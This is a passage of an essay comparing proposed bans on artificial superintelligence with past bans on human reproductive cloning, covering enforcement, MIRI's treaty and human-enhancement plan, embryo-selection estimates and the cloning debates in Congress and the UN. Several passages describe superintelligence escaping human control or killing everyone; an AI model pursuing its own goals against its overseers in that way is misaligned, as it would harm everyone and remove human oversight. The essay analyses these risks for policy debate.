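A ban would slow this trend by stopping much of the research behind it, and closing chip factories would slow it further. But someone could still find a better algorithm. A "never" advocate therefore has to accept either increasingly intrusive enforcement or a growing chance that someone will cheat. A "not yet" advocate has the same problem until the conditions are met. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that even a moratorium would be unenforceable, according to Parallel Parliament.

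Legislators could limit the enforcers' powers separately from the ban. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that emergency uses of AI by governments have automatic end dates and be overseen by independent boards that can withdraw permission. Similarly, a law could ban superintelligence permanently but let the power to search computers expire every five years unless legislators renewed it. If they didn't renew it, the ban would still be law but might be impossible to enforce.

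### Oligarchs in the case for a ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders has put concentrated power near the centre of his campaign. His office presented his bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" and quoted him as saying that humanity's future must not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

This combines two fears that conflict. An oligarch gains lasting power only from a machine he can control, and if nobody can control it, he is as helpless as everyone else. It is reasonable to fear both outcomes while nobody knows which is more likely, but they call for different remedies. Better engineering might solve the control problem and leave the oligarchs stronger than ever. Public ownership could take superintelligence away from them, but a president might then use it to seize power. Sanders's permanent ban would forbid both the companies and the government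 from having superintelligence.

The bill's new AI agency would belong to the president's cabinet, so Congress would need to keep presidents from using it to get private access to the most advanced models.

In the Lords debate of January 2026, Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, warned that a small group could use superintelligence to make most people "obsolete and politically powerless". He added that states or corporations might use tools such as live facial recognition to keep a repressive worldwide regime in place for generations. He listed AI with its own goals as a separate danger, so his argument about power did not depend on the machine escaping control.

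Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", though he expected them to be hard to agree on and even harder to enforce. He did not say what should end the moratorium. If it ended once engineers had solved alignment, the small group he feared could go ahead.

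## The proposal to enhance human intelligence before building superintelligence

David Krueger wants to use the time during a ban to settle the technical and social questions that superintelligence raises. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people as they are now could settle the main technical question, which is how to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. They want governments to stop AI development by treaty while scientists look for ways to make some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today. The enhanced people would then work out how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment".

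### The treaty

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. They propose making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or to publish research on more powerful AI techniques. If a country built a dangerous data center anyway, they would want other governments to destroy it, by bombing if milder measures failed. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they predict that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children will sincerely help to enforce a treaty.

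*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2026), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could interview them and rely partly on whistleblowers.

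The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending it: an alignment field with years of successes, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, commits countries to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

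Enhancing human intelligence is Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess about how humanity might meet the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest. It is not itself one of those conditions, so a government that disliked the idea could still sign the agreement.

### Why they reject "never"

MIRI's *The Problem* says that its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively soon. Roman Yampolskiy gives a similar figure, 99%, but he thinks nobody can ever control a superintelligence, while MIRI's figure is about what will happen if today's researchers build one.

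Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on the book's website. Alignment "does not look to us like it is fundamentally unsolvable", they write, but they think people are nowhere near solving it and could not tell if they had. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they were about to turn lead into gold. Physicists can now do this by knocking particles out of lead atoms, so the goal was possible, but the alchemists could not tell real knowledge from a feeling of enlightenment. In most fields such mistakes are harmless, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody alive to try again.

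Albert Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, from very little evidence. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to scientists and funders, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" could do such work reliably and notice when they were fooling themselves.

If they are right about the alchemists, the first condition of the 2025 statement is too weak, because a broad consensus among scientists who cannot recognise a solution would prove very little. MIRI also uses scientific consensus as a test, but says that superintelligence should not be built until there is one "at minimum", which allows for further conditions.

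Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. He gave his reasons in a Clearer Thinking interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He said that nearly all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from people using their intelligence to solve problems and invent things, and that a far greater intelligence that people could steer might bring abundance they could not reach without it.

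Nick Bostrom gave the philosophical version of this argument in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He defined an existential catastrophe as one that either kills off intelligent life from Earth early or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for a good future. Humanity could survive for a million years and still suffer the second kind if its civilisation stopped developing far short of its potential. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach most of that potential, a ban that lasted for ever would be such a catastrophe, while a delay of fifty years would take up very little of a future that might last for millions. The argument depends on counting good lives that never happen as a loss. Someone who agrees with Bill McKibben that people already have enough will not see this as a loss, and may also doubt that the best human future needs superintelligence.

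### Ways of making people more intelligent

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2024) compares ways to enhance human intelligence. Benson-Tilsen wants many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, this would be about 205, if a test could measure it. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and only about 117 billion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that little is known about the methods, and labels his summary of them a "table of made-up numbers".

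Brain implants would be attractive because they could help adults. Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would do much for creative thinking, since nobody knows how to write software that does useful parts of a brain's work. He has more hope for extra wiring between regions of one brain, but a large benefit would probably take over a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and electrodes tend to kill nearby neurons. Linking two people's brains might take only about a hundredth as many connections, though he is unsure it would make them much better at hard philosophical problems.

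A more radical method is to copy a brain into a computer, usually called uploading or whole-brain emulation. An uploaded person could think faster than other people and would not be limited by the size of a skull. In 2024 Bourgon cited uploading as an example of the enhancement Yudkowsky and Soares favored. Benson-Tilsen considers it among the riskiest options, because researchers would have to guess at many details and might produce a mind with distorted values. AI companies might also learn how to build general AI from a partly successful attempt. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares now stress modest biological enhancement.

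Gene editing in an adult brain would have to reach a great many cells without damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations. He expects the most from changing the genes of embryos, or of the eggs and sperm that make them, and writes that this "is the way that will work."

One objection to all the biological methods is that evolution should already have found any easy improvement. If a small genetic change made people cleverer without any disadvantage, it would probably have spread. But the disadvantage may no longer matter. A brain that needed more food, for example, would have been a serious handicap in a famine but would hardly be a problem in a modern city.

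### How much embryo selection could add

The simplest genetic method is already on sale. A couple has several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory tests the embryos' DNA, and a doctor implants the one with the highest predicted IQ. The prediction adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants.

The expected gain is roughly

15 × √(R²/2) × k.

R² is the share of the differences in IQ among people that the predictor can explain. It is halved because the embryos are siblings, and siblings differ less than strangers do. k is how far the best of a group usually stands above the group's average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

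In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed that predicted IQs among a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The formula gives this figure for a predictor that explains half the differences in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. The first column of gains below is theirs, and the others apply the same formula to weaker predictors.

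| Embryos to choose from | Predictor explains 50% | 33% | 12% | 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 7.6 |

Real predictors are much weaker than the one Shulman and Bostrom assumed. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate that common genetic variants could explain at least 33% of the differences in measured intelligence, and treated the resulting gain of about 9 IQ points from ten embryos as a ceiling. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the upper limit at about 6 points. He writes that predictors published in 2022 explain 4.9% of the differences, which would add less than 4 points. A commenter at Aporia, an online magazine, reported that the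 calculator of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, shows about 7 points. That figure comes from the seller and assumes that the best embryo will implant. Six extra points would not produce anyone like Einstein, though a parent might value them.

Testing more embryos does not help much, because the best of a thousand is only about twice as far above average as the best of ten. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also considered repeated selection. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryo, combine them with those from other embryos, pick the best of the new batch and start again. Several generations could pass in the laboratory within a few years, without anyone being born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain at under 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and under 130 after ten rounds. With a predictor that explained 12% of the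 differences in intelligence, these limits would halve.

Benson-Tilsen has a similar plan that selects among lab-grown cells before making an embryo. He estimates that, once the technique exists, selection could raise the predicted score by ten standard deviations in a few months for about $100,000. Predictors explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is over a third, and the child would gain at least 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. That is less than half of his target, so he would need about twice as much selection or a much better predictor.

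The sum also assumes that effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed. Evidence from farm animals suggests that they might. Farmers have bred chickens that grow about four times as large as those of the 1950s in the same time, far outside the original range. But the birds often have weak legs and failing hearts, and nobody would accept comparable side effects in a child.

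Scientists have not yet solved the last step. To develop into a baby, a cell needs the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control which genes are active. Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck is restoring those marks in lab-grown cells.

### Whether there is time

Benson-Tilsen writes, "It takes a long time; the baby has to grow up." If scientists had a safe method by 2036, the first children would be 25 in 2061. If they then needed ten years to solve alignment, a ban would have to hold until 2071.

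If nobody stops it, AI is likely to arrive before enhanced people could help. Bourgon reported that when MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for general AI was nine years away, around 2032. A child born from an embryo selected today would be about five by then. Under Benson-Tilsen's survey, someone who had worked on enhancement for several years before switching to AI alignment commented that there was not enough time for even one generation, let alone five or ten. Methods for adults would be quicker, but Benson-Tilsen thinks even an enhanced adult might need about ten years to master a new field.

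Yudkowsky and Soares agree with much of this. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or ...". They would shut down the AI companies first, and do not expect enhanced researchers to win a race against the rest of the industry. They are also unsure enhancement would work, and want humanity to invest in other plans too.

The plan can therefore work only if the treaty does. Scher and colleagues, like Davidson and colleagues, use an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion in the twenty years the first enhanced children took to grow up, and ordinary computers would become dangerous. This is why the draft treaty bans research as well as large training runs. But its inspectors would have to keep thousands of clever people from having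 and sharing certain ideas for two generations. It is encouraging that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since then. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a ban on superintelligence could not be allowed even one such failure.

Scher and colleagues say leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project to build superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. If that happened in 2050, the people with enhanced intelligence who were supposed to make superintelligence safe might still be at school.

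### Whether more intelligent people would be safer

Some people with enhanced intelligence might go to work for AI companies. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen asks whether enhancement would therefore raise the risk from AI, and concludes that it would probably lower it. His first argument is that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. This is a reasonable challenge to people who would leave things as they are, but it does not settle much, because someone can believe that a wiser and cleverer humanity would be safer in the end and still fear the first thirty years, when a few people would be far ahead of everyone else.

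His better argument is that doing good on a large scale takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone can cut a patient open, but it takes a trained surgeon to help one that way. Careless developers can also learn by trial and error until they build a superintelligence, whereas those who want a safe one must get it right the first time. Extra intelligence should therefore help the careful side more. But the careless side needs less help. If developers are already close to building a dangerous superintelligence, a small increase in intelligence may be enough for them, while the careful researchers still have most of their work to do.

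Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter researchers to see the danger more vividly, and company leaders to find it harder to ignore warnings from people plainly smarter than themselves. He admits that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. A worrying example is John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of his century, who favored a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares mention him alongside Einstein as a starting point for enhancement.

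Bourgon recalls that MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and that Yudkowsky soon decided this was completely wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares do not make that assumption about people either. They argue that enhanced humans would be trustworthy because they would have the same kind of brain and the same basic feelings as everyone else, and because people seem to have a chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. This is much more promising than trying to read an AI's motives, at least for modest enhancement, but it works less well for uploads. One reader of Bourgon's post worried that even the nicest uploaded person, given enormous power and millions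 of years of thinking time, might destroy everyone else by accident.

Enhanced researchers would also have to convince everybody else. If ordinary scientists cannot tell a real solution from a false one, they could not check what the enhanced researchers announce, and the public would have to trust a small group. The fern in Anthony Aguirre's analogy has the same problem with General Motors, though the gap between ordinary and enhanced scientists would be much smaller. Mathematicians can often check a proof that they could never have found, so ordinary scientists might be able to follow the theory once somebody explained it. But they would still have to rely on the enhanced group to judge whether the theory described the real machine.

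Such a group would be well placed to seize power, since it alone would know how to build an obedient superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this worry "entirely reasonable". They think the problem is easier to solve than alignment. That is probably true, but by their own account it is a low standard.

### Who would get it

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's survey was terrified by the list of methods because only a small fraction of the world's population could use them. IVF is already too expensive for many families, and few could pay another $100,000 for repeated selection. Rich parents could buy an advantage for their children, who would then pass it on to their own children.

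Benson-Tilsen partly agrees. When only a few people have a powerful technology, he writes, they can use it to escape the majority's rules. He expects enhancement to strengthen the majority only if it becomes widely available. Some governments could pay for it, as some already pay for IVF, but those of the poorest countries could not. Women would also have to go through IVF to take part, and many would refuse.

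Wide access to enhancement is in tension with the original plan. Aligning a superintelligence might take a few hundred extraordinary researchers, whom an institution could choose and monitor. If millions of people had the same abilities, nobody could screen them all for kindness, but no small group would hold so much power.

The children cannot consent either. Benson-Tilsen notes this and replies that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. That would help the children, but it does not answer the complaint that somebody created them to do a job. Parents have always had hopes for their children, and these children could become dancers instead. But if most of them chose other work, the plan would fail, so the people running it would have a strong reason to steer them towards mathematics.

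### A second division among supporters of a ban

Many people who oppose ever building superintelligence also oppose enhancing humans. McKibben's main target in *Enough* was genetic engineering, and his example of a marathon runner with engineered genes applies equally to a mathematician whose parents paid for her talent. H.F., who favored a future without general AI, also wanted no life extension, uploading or other transhumanist projects (attempts to take people beyond their natural limits).

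Catholic teaching goes further, because it rejects IVF itself. In *Dignitas Personae* (2008), the Vatican's doctrinal office also condemned genetic engineering for enhancement and warned that it would encourage a eugenic mentality. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2024 against the destruction of embryos in IVF. Choosing one embryo in ten usually means discarding or freezing the other nine. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 statement, has had Joe Allen, the "transhumanism editor" of his *War Room* programme, warn the audience about such plans.

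Those who say "never" to superintelligence reject enhancing human intelligence for much the same reasons. Someone who thinks human beings should not replace themselves with something better may see little difference between a superior AI and a child with enhanced intelligence. The Bishop of Hereford asked for wisdom and love, so a higher I.Q. would not satisfy him either.

When MIRI's Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that the world can hold back from a technology without a police state, one of his examples was the taboo on editing genes that children inherit. He said tens of thousands of people could do such work, but scientists had agreed not to, partly because it meant "messing with something like what it means to be human". The plan proposed by Soares and Yudkowsky, who are also at MIRI, would probably require breaking or at least weakening that taboo.

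Enhancement could in theory suit the "never" camp. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if many more brilliant people were curing diseases and inventing things, there would be less reason to rush to build superhuman AI. A society with enough of these people might keep its ban permanently and lose little by it. But anyone who objects to both enhancement and superintelligence would have to drop the objection to enhancement to get this benefit.

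Yudkowsky and Soares propose postponing the argument over enhancement. They write that people who disagree about it can still "shake hands" on shutting down AI development, and can decide after the immediate danger whether the law should forbid enhancement or subsidise it. This is sensible advice for winning a vote on a ban, and the draft treaties allow for it, but it would not prevent conflict for long after the vote. Because the children need two decades to grow up, supporters of enhancement would want to start soon after the ban began, and they are already looking for scientists and funders. Religious and humanist supporters of the ban would then have to decide whether to oppose their recent allies.

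## Bans on human reproductive cloning

Opponents of human cloning formed a similar alliance. When scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, some people thought cloning a child was too dangerous for now, others thought it would always be wrong, and both groups asked for a ban. Their alliance failed in the US Congress and at the United Nations, but the two groups did not split over how long the ban should last.

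Scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh made Dolly the sheep by replacing the nucleus of a sheep's egg with the nucleus of a cell from an adult ewe's udder, then implanting the resulting embryo in another ewe. Human reproductive cloning would use this method to make a baby with the same nuclear genes as a living or dead person. In research cloning, scientists let the embryo develop for only four or five days, then take stem cells from it, which destroys it.

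### An expiry date or a review

President Bill Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to study human cloning. In *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), the commission concluded that the technique was "not safe to use in humans at this time". It recommended that Congress ban any attempt to create a child by cloning, with a sunset clause that would end the ban after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, an official body would report on the science and the ethics.

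Some of the religious thinkers whose views the commission examined believed that cloning a child could never be right, and others would have allowed it in some circumstances. Because the ban would have an expiry date, the commissioners did not have to choose between these views. They called it "an open question" whether the country would eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently. They also wrote that "time is an ally", because it would allow more animal experiments and more public debate.

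In *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, Clinton (1997) asked Congress on 9 June to promptly pass a bill that would ban human reproductive cloning for five years. RAFI, a campaign group now known as ETC Group, called it a "placebo ban" and complained that "a five year ban is no ban at all". Its staff expected the law to lapse at about the time commercial cloning became practical, when a new president and a new Congress would have to decide whether to renew it.

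Five years later, a panel of the US National Academies recommended a ban that Congress would review but that would not expire. *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (National Research Council, 2002), the panel's report, called for a scientific and medical review within five years and said the ban should be reconsidered "only if at least two conditions are met". The review would have to find that cloning was likely to be safe and effective, and a broad national dialogue on the social, religious and ethical issues would have to suggest that the ban should be reconsidered. These conditions are much like the two in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. The panel was slightly more cautious, because "at least" leaves room for further conditions.

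The commission and the panel both took the "not yet" position, but if Congress had done nothing, the commission's ban would have ended and the panel's would have continued. An expiry date puts the burden on people who want to keep a ban, while a review puts it on those who want to end it. RAFI therefore had a good objection to a sunset clause, especially for a technology that advances faster than Congress legislates. The objection does not apply to the panel's ban or to the one in the 2025 statement, since neither would expire automatically.

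The panel also described what would count as evidence of safety. Cloned animals, including monkeys or other primates, would have to show no more abnormalities than children conceived by IVF and similar treatments, unless researchers could prove that humans respond differently to cloning. Scientists would also need a way to check that the genes in a cloned human embryo carried the right chemical marks, and methods for detecting defects during pregnancy. The signers of the 2025 statement offered no criteria as exact as these, but the panel had an easier job because it could ask for animal experiments and use IVF as a standard.

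The panel preferred a law with heavy penalties to a voluntary halt. Some groups had already announced plans to clone people, and private fertility clinics had many of the necessary techniques. That December Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence.

### Bans meant to last

International bodies mostly took the "never" position. In Article 11 of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), member states agreed that practices "contrary to human dignity", such as reproductive cloning, "shall not be permitted". They set no end date or condition, but the declaration is not legally binding.

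The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, opened for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, binds the countries that ratify it. They must prohibit any attempt to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, "whether living or dead", and may not make exceptions for reasons such as public health. But any country can leave the protocol on about three months' notice, so the ban binds each country only as long as its government wants it to.

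The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) considers whether somebody might one day clone a child without treating it as a mere instrument, and concludes that even this would not justify cloning. This is the "never" position in its ethical form, because the refusal stands even when the main objection no longer applies. The report is more flexible about scope. It leaves each country to define "human being", so governments that disagreed about the status of embryos could sign the same text.

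The President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush appointed, went further than the two earlier American panels. In its report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), all 17 members who took a position wanted to ban the cloning of children. They warned that if the country settled for "a mere moratorium", it might lose its best chance of a permanent ban before anyone had cloned a child. A practice is easier to forbid before people depend on it. Supporters of Sanders and Casar's bill could make the same argument about superintelligence, which nobody owns or uses yet.

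The President's Council on Bioethics also argued that the danger might never go away. In experiments on six species of mammal, more than 89% of implanted cloned embryos did not survive to birth, and many of the animals born alive had abnormalities or developed them later. In one study, almost a third of the cows pregnant with clones died late in pregnancy. Because species differ, even better results in animals would not show that the method was safe for humans, so somebody would eventually have to try it on a child who could not consent. The council concluded that there seemed to be "no ethical way" to discover whether cloning could become safe.

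Dean Ball reasoned similarly about the 2025 statement but drew the opposite conclusion. He objected to a ban that would prevent the experiments needed to lift it, whereas the council thought the ban should stay in place if those experiments were wrong.

IVF is an awkward example for the council because critics said before the first IVF birth in 1978 that even testing the method would be an unethical experiment, and it later became routine. The council answered that a fortunate result did not prove the first doctors were right to take the risk, and that cloning interferes with nature much more deeply. This is a reasonable reply about the ethics of taking the risk, but IVF should still make people cautious about predicting that a technique will never be safe. The council noted in 2002 that nobody had cloned a primate. Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, although most of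 their cloned embryos had failed.

Council members objected to cloning children even if the technique were perfected. They argued that parents have so far had to accept whatever child they got, whereas a cloned child would be more like a product made to a chosen design. People would also compare the child with the person whose genes she shared, and a woman who cloned herself would be her daughter's genetic twin.

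The council granted that cloning might be defensible in exceptional cases, such as sparing a child from a genetic disease, but did not think these cases justified the harm of allowing it. A person can therefore support a permanent ban without believing that every breach would be wrong. Someone might think the same about superintelligence if they believed that some people could use it for good but that no law could keep it from people who would do harm with it.

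### What "contrary to human dignity" means

Nobody thinks identical twins have less dignity because they share their genes, so the objection must be to making a copy on purpose. The Council of Europe called the deliberate creation of genetically identical people an "instrumentalisation of human beings", which is close to Kant's rule against using a person merely as a means. Its explanatory report adds that a third party would fix the child's genes in advance, and that everyone has an interest in keeping their genetic make-up essentially random. UNESCO did not explain Article 11, though an earlier article connects dignity with not reducing people to their genetic characteristics.

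Caulfield and Chapman (2005), in *Human Dignity as a Criterion for Science Policy*, distinguish two uses of the word "dignity". In research ethics, people usually appeal to dignity to protect the right to choose, for example to refuse to take part in an experiment, but in arguments about cloning they appeal to it to limit choice. A woman who freely decided to clone herself would be acting against dignity in this second sense, even if nobody complained.

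In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the British Medical Journal that dignity is "a useless concept" in medical ethics. She thought appeals to dignity either restate a clearer principle, such as respect for people's autonomy, or are only slogans. Applied to cloning, her criticism is that calling it "contrary to human dignity" condemns it without explaining how it violates dignity. In 1997 she had told the National Bioethics Advisory Commission that a supposed affront to the dignity of the species was a flimsy reason to restrict science if opponents could find no greater harm.

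Caulfield and Chapman make a similar complaint about the President's Council on Bioethics, which put dignity in the title of its 2002 report without explaining what dignity was or how cloning would offend it. They suspect that the word is sometimes used to make disgust sound respectable. At a council meeting in December 2005, a speaker acknowledged this criticism and noted that the phrase "human dignity" appeared only about 15 times in the report, apart from the title and running heads.

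The complaint is justified about the report's title but less so about its contents, because the council's points about manufacture, identity and family life are arguments that a reader can accept or reject. The council could make most of them without mentioning dignity, which gives some support to Macklin's claim that medical ethics would lose nothing by dropping the word. It also means that the case for a permanent ban does not depend on the word.

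Schulman answered Macklin in *Bioethics and the Question of Human Dignity*, an essay for the council. He agreed that dignity is a confusing idea, and traced it to ancient ideas of excellence, the Bible, Kant, and constitutions and declarations written after the Second World War. These sources can conflict. Kant based dignity on the capacity for rational choice, which a clone would have too, so a strict Kantian may struggle to explain why it matters how the clone was conceived. But Schulman pointed out that people who dismiss every religious basis for dignity still have to say what about human beings obliges others to respect them. He tentatively defended a broader idea of dignity as "humanity".

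A stronger reply to Macklin is that the principles she preferred do not easily cover cloning. Suppose the method were safe and a couple cloned their dying daughter to replace her. Cloning would not make the new child worse off, since she would not otherwise exist. It would not override her choices either, since she was not there to make any. Many people would still think the parents had wronged her by making her a substitute for someone else. To explain that wrong, they would need a concept other than harm or autonomy, and they usually appeal to dignity.

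Macklin could answer that in such a case nobody has done anything wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2025) defend a similar view in *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice*. They discuss a future technique in which one person would supply both the egg and the sperm for a child, at least one of them grown from stem cells. They argue that once the technique is safe, a government needs a positive reason to forbid it, and that a parent's vanity is not one, because nobody has an enforceable right against other people's vanity. They think this counts against bans on safe cloning too.

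Caulfield and Chapman would keep the word "dignity" if the people who use it say exactly what offends them. They want it to open a debate, not to be a "door closer". This is good advice for a discussion, but legislators who want a permanent ban may like the word because it closes debate. Laboratory research could one day show that cloning had become safe, but a ban based on dignity would end only if people changed their minds about what dignity requires.

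### How the alliance broke

Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to stop people from cloning children, yet Congress never passed a law against it. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, Rep. Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the first of the failed bills in early March 1997, days after the news about Dolly.

People who believed that human embryos deserve protection wanted to ban research cloning as well, because it destroys them. Most scientists and patients' groups wanted to ban only implanting a cloned embryo in a womb. Many of the embryos' defenders could not vote for this narrower law, since it would let scientists create embryos as long as they later destroyed them. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not pass any ban. In the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone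 or Not to Clone*, the executive director of the President's Council on Bioethics explained that the two issues were linked, so "no cloning bill can move forward". The council pointed out that Congress was in effect allowing people to clone children.

The two sides disagreed about what to ban, but some people sought a compromise over how long a ban would last. On research cloning alone, seven members of the bioethics council would have permitted it, seven would have banned it and three favoured a moratorium. Ten members, presumably those who wanted a ban or a moratorium, then recommended a four-year moratorium on research cloning alongside a permanent ban on cloning children. The other seven wanted research to proceed under regulation. PBS (2002) reported that Sen. Sam Brownback, a leading supporter of banning all cloning, also said he would consider a two-year moratorium on research if he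 lacked the votes for a permanent ban.

People who think a practice is always wrong will sometimes accept "not yet" as the best they can get. Those who accepted the council's four-year moratorium for that reason took a risk, because it would have lapsed unless Congress acted. "Not yet" advocates who support a permanent ban on superintelligence take the opposite risk, that Congress will leave the ban in place too long.

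In December 2001, the United Nations General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. By 2003, Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted a treaty against all human cloning, while Belgium, Britain, China and 11 others wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide about cloning for research. On 6 November that year, Iran proposed on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference that the Assembly's legal committee postpone the debate until 2005. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The Assembly moved the debate up to 2004, but that November it gave up on a treaty and decided to draft a non-binding declaration, as the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*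 reports.

In its *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), the UN General Assembly asked countries to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would call for banning every form, or "to the extent that", which would let a government allow research cloning if it decides this is compatible with dignity. A spokesperson for the US mission said the declaration was "stating very clearly" that countries should outlaw all cloning, according to Times Higher Education (2005).

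Countries remained divided despite the ambiguity. The legal committee approved the text on 18 February by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001 but voted against the declaration, as did Belgium, China, France and Japan. Belgium said it would not be bound by a text with such narrow support.

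The governments all wanted to ban reproductive cloning but could not agree on a treaty, and they were not divided over how long the ban should last. Campaigners against superintelligence could make the same mistake if some of them insist on also banning general AI that others want to keep. The American bill's definition includes systems that only match human performance, which may already lead to that dispute.

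### How far the precedent goes

Campaigners for limits on AI cite cloning. In her December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, listed it among valuable technologies that people had mostly chosen not to pursue. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter treated it as already paused. "Pause" is a slightly odd word for cloning, since UNESCO and the Council of Europe set no date or condition for resuming it.

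Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has given credible evidence of a cloned baby, and dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning. The United States still has no federal ban, though several states have their own. American federal policy is closer to "not yet" than to "never". The US Food and Drug Administration has said that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, which it would refuse while safety questions remained.

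Congress passed neither of the conditional bans that its advisers recommended, so they were never tested. Australia's experience shows that a government can reopen a question without giving up the whole ban. Its 2002 law against cloning required an independent review, after which Parliament legalised research cloning in 2006 but kept the ban on cloning children.

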